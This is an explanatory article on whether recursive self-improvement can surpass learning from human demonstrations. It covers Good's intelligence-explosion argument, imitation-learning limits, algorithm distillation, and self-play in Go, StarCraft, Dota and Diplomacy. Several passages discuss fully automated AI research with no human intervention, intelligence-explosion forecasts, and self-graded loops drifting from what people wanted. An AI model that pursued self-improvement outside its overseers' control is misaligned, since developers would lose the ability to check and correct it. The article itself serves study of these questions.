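# Whether recursive self-improvement can bootstrap beyond learning from demonstrations

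## What do recursive self-improvement and learning from demonstrations mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that leave it, or its successor, better at making the next ones. A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, which a system can learn from by copying. Written text counts as a demonstration when the text is itself the work, as it is in a published proof. A newspaper story about an operation is therefore not a demonstration of surgery.

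Today's AI systems got most of their abilities from demonstrations, chiefly human writing and computer code. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) ask whether models can ever surpass people if human intelligence permanently limits the supervision they get. They also note that expert examples are expensive and experts are few. For RSI to continue past these limits, a system has to learn from something other than demonstrations, and researchers disagree about whether it can and how long that would take.

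### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might need partly random networks with something of the brain's structure. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

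The argument itself took Good three sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps, which run roughly like this:

1. People build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than people are.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed it, that means a machine more intelligent than itself.
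4. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.
5. If every machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows.

Chalmers says the argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate effort stops the machines from using their abilities.

Step 3 also assumes that a machine able to design machines can find out which designs are better. For today's systems, this is the premise in dispute. A designer with a thousand candidates, one of them superb, gains nothing until some test identifies the superb one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes evaluation part of its definition of self-improvement, in which a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs and some evaluator defines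 "better". It describes every such loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would judge designs better than people, because judging designs, like creating them, is an intellectual activity. That holds if judging takes only thought, but if it requires a trial, such as two years of watching how patients fare under a new diagnostic system, the machine has to wait for the result like everyone else. Good also started from a machine already above human level at everything, whereas developers now start from systems that learned by copying people.

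### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

People use "self-improvement" to describe a system that gets better at a task, a system that gets better at improving itself, or a loop whose gains come faster each round. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the other two.

Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving oneself. Many chess programs consult an endgame table, which stores the results of positions with few pieces left. If a program extends its own table and wins more games, it has got better at a task. If it rewrites the code that generates such tables so that every future table takes less computation, it has got better at improving itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that discusses endgame tables in this way, sets a demanding criterion for recursive self-improvement. Each successor must be able to make comparable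 further improvements with less work, and such gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a single round of improvement as a formula:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

Here *X* is what is being revised, Φ is the feedback on how well it works, and *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. The subscript is the round number. The system can get better at its task for a long time while *I* stays fixed, but the process becomes recursive only when it also revises *I*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this meaning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who defined RSI as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve.

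The two kinds of gain need different tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes checking whether a revised system performs better on a common test and, separately, whether a revised training procedure teaches better when given the same starting learner and resources. A further test is whether the improved procedure goes on to improve itself. Results of this last kind are scarce. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones.

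Acceleration is a stronger claim than recursion, because a system can get better at improving itself while its progress slows. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, conflates the two, claiming that once a system can improve its ability to improve, each step should yield exponentially more than the one before. In an invented counterexample, a system takes 100 days to find a gain that its successor could have found in 80. The successor is the better improver, but the next gain is harder. It would have taken the old system 150 days and takes the successor 120, so the second step is slower than the first.

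The reverse can happen too. Sunehag points out that progress can speed up in calendar time because more people and machines work in parallel, even while each comparable advance takes more total work. Chalmers distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. If machine designers double their own speed every two years of working time, the calendar gaps between doublings are two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, even if the designers become no more intelligent. Chalmers says that physical limits would cut this series short.

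Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can also be confused with automated AI research. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that "RSI" often refers to full automation, with no human intervention needed. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI, from writing code to choosing experiments, and it is a matter of degree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automatic graders and computing hardware together. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that each round of improvement helps produce the next.

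### Learning chess from records or by playing

Imitation learning means training a system to predict or reproduce what a demonstrator did. For chess, a developer gives the program each position from a large collection of recorded games and adjusts it until its predictions match the moves the players chose. The program picks up the players' mistakes along with their skill, though, and the records contain only ideas that occurred to at least one of them.

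Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial, in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely. A chess program trained this way becomes more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost. It needs no examples of good moves. In self-play, a form of RL, the system produces its own opponents or tasks by acting against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a famous example.

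Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right without a human judge. In chess, a short program that implements the rules can determine who won. Proof checkers verify mathematical proofs, and test suites check software by running it and comparing its output with the expected output.

The reward in chess is sparse, which means it arrives rarely, often only at the end of a long task. A player who loses on move 40 has made 40 choices but received only one result, and cannot tell from it which choice lost the game. Good moves turn up more often in wins, but it takes a great many games for that pattern to show.

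Chess programs can do this because their feedback cycle, the time from taking an action to learning how well it worked, is short. A tournament game between two people may take several hours, but a computer can play both sides of a game in seconds and run thousands of games at once. If each game took a year, a program would learn almost nothing in a human lifetime, even with the same rules and reward.

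### How developers make a language model

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are trained with a combination of the two methods from the chess example, starting with learning from records.

Pre-training is imitation learning. The model learns to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, across a huge collection of books, web pages and source code. This collection has lately become less purely human, because developers now write much of their code with coding agents. Sunehag cites the code-sharing site GitHub's count of 7.38 billion commits (saved code changes) for September 2026, over five times the September 2025 figure. Some of the code written this way is selected to train later models.

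Fine-tuning on expert examples comes next. Harvard's Belfer Center describes one common form, instruction tuning, as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses. For instance, a developer might hire a lawyer to write good answers to legal questions. The model is still learning by imitation, but from fewer and better demonstrators.

RL comes next and depends less on demonstrations. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and RL trains the main model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT combined this with fine-tuning on examples. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so training on their preferences is limited by what they can judge rather than what they can do themselves.

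The other version, RL with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model writes attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with several recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

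Pre-training and fine-tuning depend on demonstrations. RL can do without them in principle but relies on them heavily in practice, because a network with random weights would produce gibberish, fail every test, and never earn a reward to learn from. Imitation makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed. RL also draws on human expertise because professionals help write the problems and grading procedures. According to Sunehag, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved such RL environments.

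### AI research and everything else

Whether a self-improving loop can pass human level depends on the task. It might do so in AI research or in everything else people do, and the obstacles differ between the two.

AI research happens largely on computers. Much of it is writing code, and many of its experiments produce a numerical result. But the AI Security Institute reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. There is no test suite for identifying promising ideas. Outside AI research, feedback tends to be slower and to come from patients, customers, courts and harvests.

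Forecasts often combine a claim about AI research with a claim about every field. In November 2026, Salvaggio reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away, and that these would lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Salvaggio objects that the recent gains are in tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't show that models are advancing in the other ways self-improvement requires. This objection has some force against the claim about AI research, but much more against the claim about every field, where checkable answers are rarer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that experts disagree even about how likely AI research is to accelerate dramatically.

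The most confident view is that a system can move beyond human demonstrations by learning from its own experience. In this view, humans only provide examples to start the process. The system then generates its own practice, grades it and learns from it, as a chess program does in self-play. Yang and colleagues offer this as a vision of where the field could go.

Others say yes, with some delay. The loop would first surpass people in AI research, where it can run experiments quickly, and would invent ways of learning that need far less data. Systems would then surpass people in other fields once they had gathered the smaller amount of experience they still needed. Patel's forecast follows roughly this order.

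A third group doubts that anything invented in a data centre can replace real-world experience. If skill at running a company or treating the chronically ill comes from seeing how decisions turn out, systems could surpass humans at these tasks only through long deployment in the world, and faster computers would not shorten that time by much.

Some people expect each round of improvement to work but bring smaller gains, because each round takes more effort than the last or because the system's own grading drifts away from what people wanted. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued, against Yudkowsky, that improvements will accumulate slowly. By contrast, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges diminishing returns but cites preliminary evidence that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could overcome them and compress years of AI progress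 into months.

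## How far can a system get by imitation alone?

All these forecasts start from systems that learned by copying people, so how much a self-improving loop has to add depends on how far copying can go. In practice, a simple imitator can end up well below the demonstrator. Under some conditions it ends up above, even though it gets a perfect score by doing exactly what the demonstrator did and nothing in its training rewards doing better.

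### How small errors grow

A program that learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver might pick the wrong action only once in a thousand steps, as long as it stays in situations like those in the recordings. But the driver never drifted towards the ditch, so the recordings contain no examples of steering away from it. After one mistake, the program is in a situation it has no data on, where a second mistake is more likely.

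In the worst case, a program that imitates a driver never recovers from a mistake, so the earlier it errs, the more of the drive it spoils. If a drive lasts *T* steps and the program errs with probability ε at each one, it spoils roughly ε*T*²/2 steps on average. With ε at 0.001 and *T* at 100, that is about 5 steps per drive, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. Doubling the length of the drive raises the average from about 5 to about 19.

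Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general version of this. Let *J* be the total cost of a drive, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π\* be the demonstrator's way of choosing actions and π the imitator's. Then:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + ε*T*²

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of *T*. Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects advice about the situations the imitator actually gets into:

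1. Train a program on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra loss falls to about *u*ε*T*, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get the car back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small fixed number and the extra loss grows in proportion to *T*. If the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning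 program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both.

DAgger only works when an expert is available. A system doing research beyond what any person understands would reach situations where nobody knows the right action, so no expert could supply it in step 3. That makes compounding error a more serious problem for a long self-improving loop than for a driving game, at least while the loop relies on imitation. But both bounds only limit how much *worse* than the demonstrator an imitator can do, so they don't rule out it doing better.

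### How imitators beat their teachers

A model that copies many weak chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board position or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three strength settings.

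The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 failed to beat its cap.

The gains depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. Suppose that 60% of players find the good move in a position and the other 40% make a variety of blunders. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts players would, so it also blunders 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most common move, so it rarely blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model at temperature 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of its teachers' scores. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the teachers, and it can help even with a single teacher if that teacher's mistakes are random.

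For the model capped at 1000, a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with the low temperature removing occasional blunders from otherwise reasonable play.

The 1500 model may have failed because the moves in its training data were less varied. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the datasets with higher caps. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps the ones that everybody makes. Averaging the best human experts may therefore not surpass them, since the leading people in a field are often held back by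 something that none of them has thought of. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides voting for a model to beat its teachers. They tested all three by training the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts about invented people and places, so the model couldn't have seen the facts before. In the voting test, each expert was right about as few as 20% of the facts, and the experts made different errors on the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

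The second way is to rely on different people for different topics. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that copies whatever people usually write about a legal question will mostly be copying lawyers. It can then know more law than any cryptographer and more cryptography than any lawyer. This works only if experts write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues got high accuracy when there were enough such experts, even though each knew only a small fraction of the facts.

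The third way is to combine facts known by different people. If one expert knows who Anna's employer is and another knows which city that company is in, a model trained on data from both may be able to identify the city Anna's employer is in, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues tested two-step questions of this kind. They conclude that a model can surpass its sources only if the sources differ enough from one another.

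This last route matters most for AI research. Many useful results come from applying a method from one field to a problem in another, and a model trained on text from every field is well placed to do that. The limit of imitation is therefore above the best individual's ability, perhaps well above it. But each answer in these experiments follows from facts that somebody had already written down, and none required a new experiment to discover something entirely unknown.

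### Copying someone who is learning

People do discover such things, though, and they leave records of their work in notebooks, drafts and decades of papers. Could a system learn to make discoveries by imitating these people?

Cole Wyeth, who has proposed building safe AI through imitation, argues that because people learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered with a thought experiment. AlphaZero learns chess from scratch by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2500 Elo, about grandmaster level. A transformer is then trained on the full record of AlphaZero's improvement. After that, the transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen, and it has to continue improving with no self-play or further training. Byrnes asks whether it would reach 3500, far above any human, as AlphaZero would with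 millions more games.

Byrnes is sure it wouldn't. Wyeth agreed about an ordinary transformer, but said future imitation systems could do it if they had the same game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

Byrnes (2026) gives his reasons in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, using a different game-playing program, which learns an Atari game over a million rounds. That program improves because an update rule keeps changing its weights. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. In effect, it would have to contain another learning algorithm and run it for millions of steps. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, free to consider every possible program, would find the real learning algorithm and continue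 it correctly, but training a transformer searches a far narrower set of possibilities.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe learned during that month, at least in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a new field.

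Byrnes thinks that a model can't develop ideas that are new enough by taking notes, that is, by writing down what it has worked out, reading that back, and building on it without changing its weights. He predicts that a model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed couldn't go beyond the linear algebra textbooks it was given to read in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. The concepts build on one another, and the model has to make sense of all of them afresh for each word it writes, using a fixed number of processing layers, so its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

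One commenter on the post objected that good notes get around the fixed number of layers, because they turn a conclusion that took many layers to reach into a plain sentence that the first few layers can use. The commenter added that RL could train a model to write notes that suit it, and that automating AI research might not need concepts as new as linear algebra was. The last point seems right, and it limits what Byrnes's argument implies even if he is correct. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides are predicting what notes can do. His argument also applies to models that learn only by imitation, whereas today's leading models are trained with RL as well.

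In a later exchange, Wyeth described an imitator that does change its weights as it runs. Imitation would select the update rule, which would then do the learning. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if developers had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the right one. Wyeth said that you would need a very good algorithm for continual learning before you could imitate a continual learner. This brought their positions closer together. A faithful imitation of a learner would learn, but developers would first have to solve much of the problem they wanted to use imitation for.

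### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already tried a small version of this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran ordinary RL programs on thousands of simple tasks and recorded everything each program did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. Because the recorded actions improve over time, predicting them well requires predicting the improvement. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

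One set of tasks used a "dark room", a grid of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The agent knew its own position, had 20 steps per attempt, and could locate the goal only by reaching it and receiving a reward. The transformer improved from one attempt to the next until it was close to optimal. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer's training data covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and it did nearly as well as possible on the rest. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze from images alone.

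The choice of training records mattered. Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer only on expert play, and it failed to improve in most of the tasks. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records don't show any searching. The first transformer also needed a context window long enough to hold several attempts, because a shorter one doesn't contain any improvement to imitate. If the same is true of research, finished proofs and polished papers are poor demonstrations of discovery, and abandoned drafts would be more useful.

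This may not refute Byrnes, who is rightly hesitant to take the paper at face value. In the dark room, the goal stays in the same place from one attempt to the next, so a transformer could do well by returning to where it last got a reward, or wandering about if it hasn't had one yet. That rule is useful for finding things in rooms but wouldn't help with chess.

The paper's most persuasive test is simpler. The agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms 100 times and tries to collect as many rewards as possible. The better arms were nearly always odd-numbered in the training tasks and even-numbered in the test tasks. A transformer that had only learned to prefer odd arms would have done badly on the test tasks, but this one did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. It must therefore have picked up something like the algorithm's method of trying arms and favouring those that give more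 rewards. Imitation can evidently pass on a learning method when the method is as short as this one.

None of these tests shows the imitator surpassing its teacher. The original programs trained until they had essentially mastered each task, so the transformer's data included near-perfect play. The transformer needed fewer attempts than the original programs, but they finished slightly ahead. Byrnes compares results like this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat that boss, which is different from learning how to work out a new one. He proposes cutting off the teacher's record well before the teacher reaches its best and seeing whether the imitator keeps improving. A commenter offered a later paper as an example of an imitator that did, but withdrew the claim after going through the paper's graphs with Byrnes.

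Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe in-context reinforcement learning (RL) as solving new tasks from context without changing any weights. Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, produced this ability by training a transformer to predict the best action, which requires someone to know the best action already. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B while it worked on RL problems. They found signs of temporal-difference learning, a standard RL method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. Language models can therefore acquire at least some of the mechanisms of learning without being trained on the records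 of an RL program.

The nearest thing to Byrnes's test is *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023), which replaced real learning histories with artificial ones made by adding noise to the actions of an existing program. In some runs that program was mediocre, and the transformer still outperformed it, with no examples of optimal play in its data. So an imitator can continue an upward trend beyond the best performance in its data. But the tasks included the same dark room and the same key and door, where getting better mostly means wasting fewer steps, which an imitator can keep doing without any new ideas. Getting from 2500 to 3500 at chess takes ideas that appear nowhere in the data, and neither Byrnes nor his critics point to an imitator that has found any.

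## How does self-play pass human examples, and what does it require?

AlphaZero, the program in Byrnes's thought experiment, does find chess ideas that its makers never showed it. It learns them through a training loop that DeepMind first built for the board game Go. The loop uses no human games, but it relies on several features of board games that most kinds of work lack.

### The loop

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the first version, AlphaGo Zero. A neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. A tree search, which looks ahead by trying out moves and replies, then improves on the network's suggestions. Training goes like this:

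1. The network starts with random weights, so its outputs are worthless.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't yet examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the search averages that estimate into its score for every move along the line.
3. The search gives more simulations to moves that the network rates as probable and that have scored well so far. The program then chooses its move according to the share of simulations each one received.
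4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's shares, and its estimates towards the actual results.
6. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

For each position, step 5 tries to make this quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, **π** is the share the search gave each move, and **p** is the probability the network gave each move. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

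Suppose the network assigns a 60% probability to a capture and 5% to a quiet move. The search simulates the capture a few hundred times, finds a reply that wins back more stones than the capture took, and shifts most of its remaining simulations to the quiet move. Training then teaches the network to prefer the quiet move without searching. When a similar position comes up again, the search can start from that preference and spend its simulations on the moves that follow.

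This is a true bootstrap, because the network learns from a stronger player that consists of the same network plus the computation used for search. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. (A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of the time.) As the network improves, the search improves too, which gives the network an even stronger player to learn from.

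Search alone could just amplify the network's mistakes. Step 4 prevents this by bringing in information from outside the network. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and influence, and it eventually favored corner sequences that professionals hadn't known.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of self-play training.

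Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. These are the results of the 100-game matches in the two papers:

| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
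| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. Both learned from human games before training through self-play. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs.

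AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop is only partly recursive. In Liu and colleagues' formula, part of the improver *I* changes each round because the search uses the latest network. But people wrote the search procedure and the learning rule, and AlphaGo Zero could not revise either. Checking for improvement, the problematic step in Good's argument, was also easy. A new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

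### What the loop relies on

Silver and colleagues listed everything about Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The search uses the rules to work out the board position after each move it considers. Applying them takes very little computation. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games at nearly 1,400 a second. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would need about 240 lifetimes to play as many.

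DeepMind later relaxed part of this requirement. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched using those predictions instead of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi. But it learned to make these predictions by playing huge numbers of real games, so it still needed an environment where each attempt takes almost no time or money.

The loop also needs a definite result. Even in Go, the scoring rules that people use aren't well defined if a game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled, so Silver and colleagues trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any final position. Writing a rule to score a finished school reform or a new theory of inflation would be much harder.

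Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which of their moves were better. Ignoring draws, the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, the most a win or loss can carry. If the learner wins only once in a thousand games, each result carries about 0.011 bits on average, so nearly 90 such games are needed to match one game between equals. A program that plays a copy of itself stays close to the one-bit maximum however good it gets. In mathematics, the difficulty of an open problem doesn't adjust to the learner, so something has to produce problems of suitable difficulty. Researchers have tried using language models to do this.

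The last requirement is less obvious. Chess, shogi and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the average score of strategy *x* against strategy *y*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games of this kind, if players may randomise,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

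If this common value is *V*, some strategy guarantees an average score of at least *V* against every possible opponent. If self-play reaches a point where neither copy could do better by changing its strategy, each copy has such a strategy. The guarantee also holds against people, even if the copy has never played one.

Self-play may not reach that point, though. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it can cycle through strategies where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A rock-paper-scissors program that always trains against its latest version could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to train against an even mixture of all earlier versions. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium.

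Self-play that converges in theory may also be a long way from converging in practice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned through a similar loop. The attacking programs won more than 97% of their games against it. They weren't good at Go, but they had found odd positions in which KataGo blunders. Self-play had made KataGo much better than people in the positions it usually reached, but millions of games against itself hadn't exposed its weaknesses in other positions.

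### StarCraft: the same loop with too many options

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. It is still a zero-sum game with a definite winner, and computers can play large numbers of games against each other. But players can't see everything their opponent is doing, and an agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

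DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" of agents, some of which were there to find weaknesses in the others. By the end it ranked above 99.8% of players.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why they didn't start from nothing. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of actions, thousands of steps long, that both builds them and uses them well. Human games show that such strategies exist.

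The researchers measured how much this help was worth by training agents that used human games to different degrees:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

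The agent trained without human games was worse than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. The gap between their scores implies that the agent would lose more than four in five games against that opponent. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2019) reported that an early agent trained only by imitation beat the much harder "Elite" opponent in 95% of games.

In the middle rows, RL added only 84 points to imitation when the agent's play could drift away from human play, and several hundred when training kept it close. So human games were useful throughout training, as well as at the start. But these were small experiments on a single map, with a limit of ten billion steps. An agent with no human games might have got much further in a longer run.

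### Dota: human knowledge in the reward

A few months before the AlphaStar paper, OpenAI showed that a system can learn a game this complicated without human examples. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. It started from random weights and learned by self-play over about ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in both games of a match.

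People still built a good deal of their knowledge of Dota into the program. OpenAI used a shaped reward, which gave the program points not only for winning but also for things its designers thought useful along the way, such as collecting gold and killing enemies. Handwritten scripts decided which items to buy, and the match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The shaped reward made training much faster, but it may not have been essential. OpenAI reported in 2018 that a one-against-one version trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly but still reached the level of semi-professional players. So a learner can get by with less human guidance if it can easily get enough practice. When practice takes place outside a computer, the time and resources it requires become the main concern.

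### Diplomacy: when other players have habits

Diplomacy has exact rules and a clear result, and simulating it takes little compute. But its seven players have to help one another to make progress, which removes the guarantee that makes self-play safe in chess.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play a form of Diplomacy in which players can't talk, using no human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, the same approach produced an agent whose play didn't fit with that of agents trained on human games, and it did poorly when surrounded by them.

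A game like this can have several stable ways of playing. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, for example, but a skilled driver who kept to the left would be dangerous in a country that drives on the right. An agent trained only with its own copies may settle on conventions that nobody else uses. More self-play doesn't help, because the copies share those conventions and playing with them reveals no mistake.

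*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that agents trained by self-play on a cooperative cooking game worked very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human behaviour made better partners for people.

Meta's Diplomacy researchers later returned to using human games. Their next agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play but was penalized for straying too far from human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games.

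This problem should matter less for AI research than for most work. Whether a new training method reduces a model's errors doesn't depend on anyone's habits, whereas the success of a negotiator, a teacher or a manager depends on how other people react. AI research has other shortcomings as a game, because large experiments are expensive and there is no opponent to adjust the difficulty.

### Do fields outgrow imitation?

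Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, has observed that fields often use imitation to get RL started and later drop the imitation. If this pattern holds generally, today's dependence on human text could be temporary, and we could infer little from the limits of imitation about where self-improving systems end up.

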